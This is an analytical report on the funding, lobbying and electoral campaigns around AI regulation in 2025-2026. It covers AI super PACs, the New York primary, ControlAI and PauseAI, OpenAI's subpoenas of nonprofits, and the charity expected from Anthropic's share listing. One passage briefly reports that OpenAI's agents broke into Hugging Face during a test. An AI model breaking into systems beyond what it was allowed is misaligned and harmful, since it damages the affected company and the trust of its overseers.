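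Leading the Future discloses the donors to its super PAC, but it also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that does not disclose its other donors. Perplexity, an AI company subject to the ban on political contributions from federal contractors, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a separate company.

The secrecy matters even if it isn't hypocritical. Even under Anthropic's restriction, its gift could pay for staff and general advertising, which would free other donors' money for federal elections. The restriction also allowed spending on state elections. When Anthropic announced the gift, Public First Action launched its own advertisements for Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, while Defending Our Values PAC supported Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Nothing published shows whose money paid for the Blackburn advertisements.

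Because donor names are missing, it is also impossible to tell how many people control the network's money. If Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million, the concentration index could range from about 0.25, if thousands of people supplied the rest, to 0.5, if one other donor did.

### The New York primary

The two networks fought their most expensive contest over Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires AI companies to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to win the seat.

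Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target the next month, when he was far from leading the field, according to Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. One advertisement said that laws like his would create a chaotic patchwork of state rules. Another said that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, were backing him. Popular Information found the second claim inaccurate, although people in the effective altruism movement had donated to Bores, and Bankman-Fried had once supported effective altruist groups.

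Leading the Future eventually spent about $8 million against Bores. Groups that favoured AI regulation spent $19 million supporting him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). That was almost as much as the whole AI safety field received for direct advocacy in a year, by Tristan Williams's earlier estimate. The $19 million included nearly $2 million from You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen.

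Bores lost on 23 June, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies that he would not be taking his cues from either of them.

Factors other than the $8 million of attacks could explain why Bores lost despite $19 million of support. Lasher was the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, had put $10 million into supporting him. The attacks may have helped Bores at first. WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) suggests that the advertising on both sides mainly raised his profile in a crowded field. The net effect of the two networks' spending on his margin of defeat is unclear.

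Neither network got what it wanted. Leading the Future defeated a critic, but another supporter of regulation won instead, and Public First could not claim to have elected a champion. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future wanted them to be afraid of writing AI laws without the industry's involvement, and Public First wanted to show that it would defend anyone who did.

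The attacks on Bores seem to have been a weak warning to other politicians. Lasher endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies a few months later, and after the attacks, pressure from staff led Brockman to withdraw his second $25 million. But candidates elsewhere may have quietly avoided the subject, and any bills that politicians were too frightened to propose would not appear in the record.

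Both networks then spent much less on the general election. Sledge (2026) analysed federal election records for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and found that the networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on Bores. By 29 October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

### The November results

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and took control of both houses of Congress. Leading the Future still had a higher win rate than Public First. Of the 48 congressional candidates it backed, 41 (85%) won, with two races not yet called. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 (59%) won. In July, Carson had said Public First planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, according to a CNBC article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

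Most of Leading the Future's candidates held or sought safe seats, which makes its record less impressive than it looks. It entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them. It and a linked super PAC spent the most, $4.8 million, on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

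Public First's results differed by party. The winning Democrats it backed included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, though Ricketts won in Nebraska. Every candidate whom Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election lost. Gage counts 11 defeats out of 11, but this includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so ten different candidates lost.

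Totals for the whole campaign are provisional because committees don't have to file their post-election reports until 3 December. Existing counts also differ in what they include.

| Count | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's tracker, to 6 November | $72.3 million | Federal spending by super PACs that focus on AI |
| Molly White's Tech Influence Watch | $79 million | AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats |
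| Bloomberg's figures for the two main networks | At least $117 million | At least $54 million by Leading the Future and $63 million by Public First |

The tracker appears to miss some spending. It records $3.2 million for Graham instead of $4.8 million, and its total for the industry side is lower than the $28.4 million that Hashim and Irwin reported three weeks earlier for Leading the Future alone. These gaps are too small to reverse the finding that the pro-regulation side spent more.

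That result depends on counting only political groups devoted to AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million in total during the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Of that, $50 million went to Leading the Future. The remaining $66 million or so is slightly more than Public First says it spent altogether. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk, whose many businesses include an AI company, spent over $445 million. Most of this money had other purposes, but it still buys goodwill with the politicians who write AI laws.

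### Did the money change any results?

The Democratic wave makes it hard to tell whether the AI networks' support affected the results. In nearly all the contested general-election races, a candidate's party predicts the result better than which AI network supported them. Florida's 25th district is the clearest example, because the two networks backed opposing candidates. Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in the primary, beat Scott Singer, a Republican whom Public First supported. In South Carolina, Leading the Future backed the Republican, who lost.

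The wave also explains most of the perfect record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, since nine of their ten targets were Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles. His defeat is better evidence that attacks over AI money can work, but he may have lost for reasons specific to his district.

Money probably had more chance to matter in close primaries, where the candidates belonged to the same party and voters knew less about them. In North Carolina, a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman who narrowly beat a challenger from the left. Nobody knows how she would have done without the money. Estimating the effect of AI spending would require comparing many similar races, some with it and some without.

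By July, Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of their 26 completed primaries, and all of Public First's candidates except Bores had won theirs. But most of these candidates were incumbents, who usually win. The industry did worse in harder races. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and cryptocurrency groups "spent big and lost often" in Illinois in March.

Polls differ on how much voters cared about AI and data centres. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said the two were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, cites a New York Times/Siena survey in which the two together ranked 19th among voters' issues. The polls used different questions, and a voter can call AI a major factor while caring more about prices, health care and democracy.

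Voters also chose restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and that some only set zoning or approval rules. People can oppose a data centre because of its electricity use or noise without having a view on whether AI might cause a catastrophe. The votes show that campaigning against the AI industry had become popular, but they don't show that Congress will pass the laws safety groups want.

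Campaign money might also change what politicians do in office, but the early signs are poor for Leading the Future. Donalds supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats it helped most, called for "federal guardrails". The group also spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. A group that supports candidates because they are likely to win, regardless of their record on AI, may get meetings with them but can't rely on them to vote its way.

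Leading the Future may need only 41 senators to block a federal AI law, even if the House and the president support it, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Safety groups need Republican support to pass one, but most of the Republicans Public First backed lost their races.

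## What small budgets have meant for reach and strategy

Encode had only three full-time employees in September 2025, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the California safety law the group had campaigned for. A team that small can't cover Congress or pay for an election campaign on the scale of those in 2026. Small budgets have limited how many places these groups can work in and left them vulnerable when a large company used its lawyers against them. Budget size explains less about which laws the groups chose to promote or why their protests stayed small.

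### Why small teams went to the states

The Secure AI Project worked on SB 53 and on New York's RAISE Act. A small team has reason to prefer a state capital because there are fewer legislators to reach. California has 120, while Congress has 535 voting members. Several of the largest AI companies also have their headquarters in California.

Advocacy groups probably focused on the states more because California and New York were willing to pass AI laws and Congress wasn't than because their budgets were small. Meta, which has plenty of money, also concentrated on state politics in 2026. The Center for AI Policy chose to work on Congress with no more than ten staff, so a small budget doesn't force a group to work at the state level. With more money, Encode would probably still have worked in Sacramento, but it could have run campaigns in several other states at the same time.

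A small budget exposes a group to more risk. If Congress overrides state AI laws, as industry lobbyists urged in 2025, a group that works in only one or two states could lose everything it has won. A larger organisation can afford to lobby Congress to preserve the state laws it supports.

### What ControlAI's briefings cost

ControlAI, the British campaign company, briefs legislators one by one. It started in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed its statement, which describes superintelligent AI as a national security threat and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, about half in each house, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

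lgonza and a co-author, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, credit about three full-time advisers and more than 160 meetings. Both writers belong to a volunteer community that some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on their draft.

They report staff time but no budget. The table below assumes that each employee cost $160,000 a year, as at the Center for AI Policy. Three advisers working for 16 months is four years of work, or $640,000. The other rows cover ControlAI's entire staff of 9 to 15.

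| Staff counted | Total cost | Per meeting | Per signatory | Per legislator who signed after a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 UK advisers | $640,000 | $4,000 | $5,100 | $8,200 |
| All staff, if 9 | $1.9 million | $12,000 | $15,400 | $24,600 |
| All staff, if 15 | $3.2 million | $20,000 | $25,600 | $41,000 |

The last column is higher because many signatories didn't need a meeting. About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. If all 160 meetings were with politicians who weren't already supporters, about 78 signed after meeting, and the other 47 signed by email or before their meeting began.

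The first row is too low because it omits the managers and publicity staff the advisers relied on. The other two are too high because ControlAI's staff also worked on media and in other countries. British salaries may also be lower than the Center's. On the first row's figures, each meeting took six or seven working days of staff time. Part of the reason is that two people led most of the early briefings, as García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

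The cost of meeting a lawmaker also varies widely between countries. One ControlAI employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, at a cost of $1,200 each under the same assumed salary. In the US, the equivalent of 1.2 employees met 18 members of Congress in about the same time, at $8,000 each, though they also met staff at more than 90 congressional offices. American senators are harder to reach than Canadian backbenchers, and a larger budget would only partly change that.

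### What the cost per legislator hides

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found it among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians. Their count mixes MPs with peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Counting only MPs makes ControlAI look more ordinary.

| Campaign | MPs | Time | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
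| ControlAI | About 47 | 16 months | 35 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge (a referendum on EU membership) | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3 to 5 |
| The Big Ask (a climate change law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10 to 20 |

The comparison still reflects well on ControlAI in one way. Parliament had already adopted a climate target when Zero Hour started, and most of the public already wanted an EU referendum, whereas hardly any politician anywhere had signed a statement about extinction from AI. On the other hand, the Big Ask only asked MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which is easy for them to do.

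Signatures can also lose their value quickly. The Conservative Environment Network once had more than 130 MPs, but 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's supporters come from several parties, which should protect it from a bad election for any one party.

The signatures have led to some action in Parliament. Two House of Lords debates followed, and in March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Sobel also introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual members rarely become law, because Parliament gives them so little time. By July the former MP Luciana Berger was leading ControlAI's campaign in the Lords, according to Ahmed (2026), in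 *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

The largest gap is in access to ministers, who control most of what Parliament passes. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one. Google, including DeepMind, met ministers at the technology department 37 times, more than all the non-industry groups combined. Hiring more advisers might get ControlAI a few of these meetings, but ministers see Google because it invests and employs people in Britain on a scale that no campaign budget can match.

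### PauseAI's attempt at a mass movement

PauseAI's leaders argue that briefing politicians isn't enough, because they need voters behind them before they will take a risk. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but asked for more public support. Maxime Fournes runs PauseAI Global, and the post includes a request for money, so its claims warrant some caution.

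The history of insider work partly supports them. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with helping bring about President Biden's executive order and parts of the EU's AI Act. President Trump then cancelled the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law, with no large group of voters ready to defend either.

PauseAI Global has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, or about $200,000 a year. At the Center for AI Policy's cost per employee, that annual budget would pay for little more than one person. PauseAI Global has used volunteers to build groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people a month apply to join. The French branch has over 100 paying members and its own paid staff. The German branch has briefed more than 40 members of the national parliament, which suggests that volunteers can also do some of the work ControlAI does.

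The protests remain small. A handful of people came to PauseAI's first one in May 2023. About 300 marched in London in February 2026, which the group calls the largest AI safety protest so far. A month later, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined a San Francisco march called Stop the AI Race, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

Even the 300 marchers didn't all come because of extinction risk, since PauseAI organised the march with groups that worry about AI's present harms. One participant wrote in the LessWrong discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction. The same person disputed the organisers' claim that people at the closing assembly had decided on their own to support a pause, because the organisers had agreed on that demand before the march.

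A march is cheap to organise, so a lack of money probably isn't the main reason for the low turnout. Transformer blames the movement's insularity. The San Francisco crowd was mostly male and nearly all white, and carried signs that few passers-by would have understood. The article suggests starting with jobs and surveillance, which many more people worry about. PauseAI has tried this with a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which led to demonstrations in three French cities and brought in six partner organisations.

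A broader movement is harder to steer. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints. The policy writer Anton Leicht expects such a movement to end up promoting crude or unworkable proposals. A commenter on LessWrong passed on a more specific worry, that skilled political operators would redirect public anger to serve their own ends. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created to restrain American railway companies but which arguably ended up protecting them from competition. AI companies might similarly accept a ban on AI research that exempted their own.

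PauseAI replies that public anger about AI is growing anyway and somebody will organise it. A clear demand and trained local leaders would at least make the movement harder for others to take over. This is a good argument for having an organisation focused on catastrophic risk, but it doesn't show that PauseAI can keep control of a movement many times its present size.

### The split with PauseAI US

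In September 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that PauseAI Global and PauseAI US, which were already separate organisations, had recently "split acrimoniously". Its author sided with Global but gave few details.

The public arguments before the split concerned conduct, not money. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, condemns people who work for AI companies, and sometimes people in AI safety who associate with them. Dave Kasten, one of her targets, accused her of vicious personal attacks and said both organisations had refused to oppose them. A PauseAI US employee defended her view that joining an AI company is morally wrong, and said the group's top priority was getting volunteers to meet with congressional offices in their home districts.

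The dispute may have cost both groups donations. Kasten said he wouldn't give to Global either while it shared a name with Elmore's organisation. Another commenter had considered giving to PauseAI US, partly because most of the money was in a donor-advised fund. This commenter liked that Elmore thought independently of effective altruism, but was unsure about giving after reading about the dispute. Someone else hadn't given to Global because it doesn't operate in the US or China, where companies build the most advanced AI. Global now has to explain how a movement without an American branch would influence American policy.

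Elmore has also been strict about tactics. She expelled the two founders of Stop AI from PauseAI because they wanted to commit civil disobedience, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that one of the two founders had threatened to murder people at its offices. In April 2026 police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack, but a group that lets anyone join can't fully protect itself from this kind of association, which isn't the same problem for a lobbying group with ten employees.

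### Do protests and publicity change minds?

There is little good evidence on whether AI protests or paid media change opinions. Polls suggest campaigners didn't have much persuading left to do. In August 2023, 72% of Americans in the AI Policy Institute's survey already wanted to slow AI development. In a poll in autumn 2026, after three more years of campaigns, nearly 80% wanted to slow or stop it. The two results are close, though the questions differed.

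AI became more important to people in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and in September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor as finding that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week after the resignation as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. No advocacy group's spending could have produced a change that fast, although years of warnings may have helped people make sense of the news.

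Lawmakers also became more interested. Nate Soares of MIRI used to struggle to get their attention, but when he went to Washington after the resignation to meet one representative, about six came in to ask questions. Representative Greg Casar had already become worried after reading the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. A book is an inexpensive way to reach a legislator, but this one had two well-known authors and very lucky timing.

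Mass emails have achieved little so far. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000, which produced an estimated five to ten signatories, or at least 1,000 emails per signatory. In Tasmania, however, a PauseAI volunteer got a meeting with an MP by sending a single letter. MPs may be more likely to notice a first letter on a new subject than another copy of a form letter.

The Big Ask is better evidence for mass organising. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and Parliament passed the climate law three and a half years after the campaign began. But Friends of the Earth, which ran it, had at least 120 staff and a coalition of over 100 organisations, and the public already accepted that climate change was a problem. PauseAI has none of these advantages, so the Big Ask is weak evidence of what it could achieve with an extra $1 million.

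### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and Calvin himself, according to Krietzberg's *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (2025). NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk.

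Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces OpenAI's nine requests to Encode in full. Several concerned Musk, such as whether he had helped found Encode or given it money. Others were much broader and covered the name of every funder, the date and amount of each gift, and all documents about SB 53 or OpenAI's governance.

The Midas Project got similar demands about OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said answering them would have meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former OpenAI employee the group had spoken to about the plan.

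Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a routine part of the lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments without fully disclosing its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He said lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that deputies often deliver legal papers as a side job. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, described the company's involvement as "comments for harmonization with other standards".

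Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk, since a company in a lawsuit can reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying a group that has filed a brief on his side. It is a poor explanation for a request for everything Encode had on SB 53, a bill unrelated to the lawsuit. It also fits The Midas Project less well, since Johnston says the group played no part in the case. Kwon called the group "suddenly newly formed", but Johnston replied that it was 19 months old and had never taken money from Musk.

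None of the recipients seems to have published its legal costs, but the subpoenas caused other serious problems. Calvin called the period the most stressful of his career. If the subpoenas took up one Encode employee for a month, the group lost a third of its working time near the end of the debate on SB 53. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* that insurance brokers refused to cover The Midas Project after news of the subpoena. Without insurance, a small group might have to avoid criticising anyone who could afford to sue it.

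OpenAI more likely chose these groups because they had criticized it than because they were small, since the San Francisco Foundation, a large grantmaker, also received a subpoena. But a subpoena does more harm to a group with a small budget, because a large foundation has lawyers and can keep working while they reply.

If OpenAI meant to stop the groups, it failed. Encode refused to hand over its private messages, and Newsom signed SB 53. Calvin had already told a newspaper about the subpoena, but he didn't reveal how much material it demanded until the bill was signed, to avoid distracting from it. Other groups may have decided not to criticise OpenAI after seeing what happened, but there would be no record of that.

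### Are grassroots groups the most underfunded?

A LessWrong post of November 2026, written largely by grassroots groups, claimed that they were the most underfunded part of AI safety. They do get very little money. PauseAI Global's $200,000 a year is 1% of Tristan Williams's estimate for direct advocacy, and less than 0.04% of what the funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea for a new AI safety organisation, more than three times what PauseAI Global has spent in its history.

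In mid-2026 PauseAI Global had enough money to last until October. *One year of PauseAI UK* says the British branch had funding only until the end of June. PauseAI Global says it needs $300,000 a year to survive, needs about $1 million to grow as planned, and could use $3.5 million.

Small budgets alone don't show that grassroots groups are the *most* underfunded. Their supporters would have to show that extra money does more good there than in lobbying, research or anything else. PauseAI's achievements on a tiny budget are encouraging, but many of them came from unpaid workers, including Fournes, who worked without pay for two years. A donor can't buy more people like that, and new employees at market salaries might achieve less per dollar. To spend $3.5 million, PauseAI would also have to hire quickly, and rapid hiring went badly for the Center for AI Policy.

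Reputation may limit these groups as much as money does. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, who supports funding PauseAI, pointed out that a Future of Life Institute statement against superintelligence got far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. Many people seem to agree with PauseAI but don't want to be associated with it. PauseAI replied, in part, that ControlAI, another group the commenter had praised, has about ten times its budget. Both explanations could be true, since a richer group can afford better publicity and donors prefer groups with a good reputation.

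Until autumn 2026, low public concern was probably a tighter limit than either. Now that concern has risen, the case for funding organisers is stronger. PauseAI says newcomers are already arriving faster than the federation as a whole can absorb them, though some branches can cope. It also warned that a movement must exist before a crisis to make use of it, and the crisis came a few weeks before PauseAI's money was due to run out.

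Not all sympathetic observers see money as the main need. In September Astral Codex Ten encouraged its readers to join the PauseAI movement, but suggested that small donors could be most useful to partisan organisations and candidates, which some large donors can't fund. It also asked readers to pledge to attend a march on Washington that MIRI will organise if 100,000 people sign up, more than 300 times the turnout in London. The pledge is free to sign, so the number of names will show fairly directly whether money or willing people are scarcer.

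## Late 2026: money from AI companies and their staff

By November 2026, Anthropic employees had pledged shares worth about $23 billion to charity. Most of them can't sell or give away much of their stock until spring 2027, and a lot of it may go to causes like global health or animal welfare. Even a small fraction would be large next to the budgets of AI safety groups. PauseAI Global, for example, said it needed about $1 million to grow as planned. But the money would come from people who got rich at a company these groups want regulated.

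### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that staff and others have a right to receive later. Three pools of shares may go to charity.

| Pool | Value at $83 a share | When the money could start to move |
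|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $66 billion | Spring 2027, for most staff |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Partly in spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright, and it holds 5% of Anthropic's shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. It may not use its shares to pay for lobbying or political giving. That clearly rules out campaign money for a group like Public First Action, but it is less clear whether it rules out a general grant to a charity that does a little lobbying.

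About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its matching programme. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each share that newer employees pledge. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimate that the $23 billion in pledges would bring $53 billion in matches at $95 a share. If that estimate is right, longer-serving staff pledged about $15 billion and newer staff about $8 billion.

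Anthropic's seven founders promised to give away 80% of their shares. These pledges are the largest pool of money and also the least certain, because Anthropic describes them in its filing for the listing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

All three pools rise and fall with the share price. The shares opened at $111.50, and on 24 November they closed below $83, according to Teleborsa's *OpenAI, IPO potrebbe slittare a fine 2027* (2026). By 3 December they were 45% above the listing price, or about $120, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. A rise from $83 to $120 adds about $60 billion to the combined value of the fund and the employee pool. That is more than 100 times what the funders on Manifund's list gave to AI safety in 2025.

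### OpenAI's delay and its foundation

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and had hoped to complete it that year. It now aims for the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). In late November, traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance of an official announcement by June 2027 at about 28%, down from more than 50% at the start of the month.

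OpenAI's finances help explain the doubt. It had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter, compared with $567 million for Anthropic. On 1 December, OpenAI was still trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after seeking $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more in September. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* adds that executives were working through safety concerns before the listing.

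The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Each 10% of OpenAI would be worth $125 billion at the valuation the company was seeking. The foundation's three main programmes are life sciences, civil society and "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people.

In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. Manifund reports that by 1 November it had published no list of the grants and AI safety groups had no way to apply. It had named only three members of the AI resilience team. Nothing in its published plans suggests an interest in campaigns or lobbying. Advocacy groups would also have reason to hesitate before taking money from a part-owner of OpenAI while asking lawmakers to restrain the company. Encode and The Midas Project, which OpenAI subpoenaed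 in 2025, would presumably hesitate more than most.

### How much could reach AI safety

The best-known estimates cover all charitable giving. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated in May 2026 that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects about $40 billion a year, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger's figure is a projection and depends on both companies going public.

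Both figures assume fast giving. Anthropic's three pools are worth about $248 billion at the listing price, and they would have to pay out 15% of that each year to produce $37 billion on their own. American private foundations have to distribute only about 5% of their assets a year, and donor-advised funds, where many employees will put their shares, have no minimum. The historian Benjamin Soskis says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. Adam Nash expects AI workers to give sooner than earlier generations did, but he runs Daffy, a company that sells donor-advised funds to them.

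How much of the money will go to AI safety can only be guessed, but the next table shows which guesses matter most. It multiplies the employee pool of about 800 million shares, including the match, by a share price, a rate of giving and the fraction of donations that goes to AI safety. The last row uses Tristan Williams's estimate that 2.5% of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy.

| Assumption or result | Low | Middle | High |
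|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | $41.50 | $83 | $120 |
| Employee pool | $33 billion | $66 billion | $96 billion |
| Paid out each year | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Portion for AI safety | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| **AI safety, per year** | **$83 million** | **$660 million** | **$4.8 billion** |
| **Direct advocacy, per year** | **$2 million** | **$17 million** | **$120 million** |

The middle column would more than double the $566 million on Manifund's list for 2025. If the founders gave at the same rate and in the same proportions, they would add another $1.1 billion a year. The high result is almost 60 times the low one, and the share price accounts for less of that gap than either of the donors' choices.

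Those choices are hard to predict. More than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have promised at least 10% of their income to charity through Giving What We Can, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Giving What We Can has close ties to effective altruism, so some of these donors probably care about AI risk. But Anthropic has 5,300 employees, and effective altruists also give to global health and animal welfare. At least one founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children.

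The match also favours charities over lobbying groups. A longer-serving employee who pledges $1 million in shares sends $4 million to charity. If they instead sell the shares and give the proceeds to a 501(c)(4), the group gets $1 million less any tax on the sale. This assumes that the match excludes 501(c)(4)s, which seems likely because much of the money will pass through donor-advised funds. The last row of the table may therefore be too high for pledged shares. Lobbying and campaign money will probably come from shares that employees kept, and outsiders cannot count those gifts in advance.

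### Donors with ties to Anthropic

Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. They haven't named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell who controls it or what it will fund.

Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Her brother Dario is the company's chief executive. Open Philanthropy disclosed the relationship as early as 2017, when it gave OpenAI $30 million. At the time, Dario worked at OpenAI and Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela. Karnofsky later left Open Philanthropy, and joined Anthropic in early 2025.

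Critics conclude that the field's largest funder has a reason to go easy on AI companies, especially Anthropic. Its staff could pass over a group whose campaign might hurt the company, and groups hoping for a grant could guess what was welcome, without anyone being given instructions. Stan sees a broader dependence. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. If much of the next wave of such money comes from AI shares, a fall in those shares will also cut the budgets of the people who scrutinise the companies.

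The charge of softness has good answers. Coefficient's caution about campaigns dates from 2015, six years before Anthropic existed, so the stake can't have caused it. Its sister organisation has also funded lobbying for federal rules by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). And giving up a stake worth a great deal of money is a sacrifice for a donor.

Still, an interest can help keep a policy in place even if it didn't create it. Giving the shares to a nonprofit weakens the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because a higher share price would still mean more money for whatever the nonprofit supports. A list of the groups that Coefficient has funded or refused, with their positions on Anthropic, would be much better evidence than either the stake or the marriage. Outsiders can't compile one because too many political grants are missing from public databases.

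### The charge of serving Anthropic

President Trump's allies make nearly the opposite accusation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture regulators, and blamed it for state laws that he said were harming startups. On this view, safety groups help one rich company burden its competitors.

Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard. He also pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That is a fair answer about startups, but it doesn't show whether the law suits Anthropic better than its large rivals.

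The accusation has some force in the case of Public First Action, because Anthropic may have supplied as much as half of the money the group raised, and the group's candidates and Anthropic want broadly similar rules. The accusation fits most other groups badly. Encode and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund sponsored SB 1047 in 2024, when Anthropic was asking for the bill to be weakened and two years before the company gave Public First Action any money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and PauseAI want governments to stop the work that Anthropic's valuation of more than a trillion dollars depends on.

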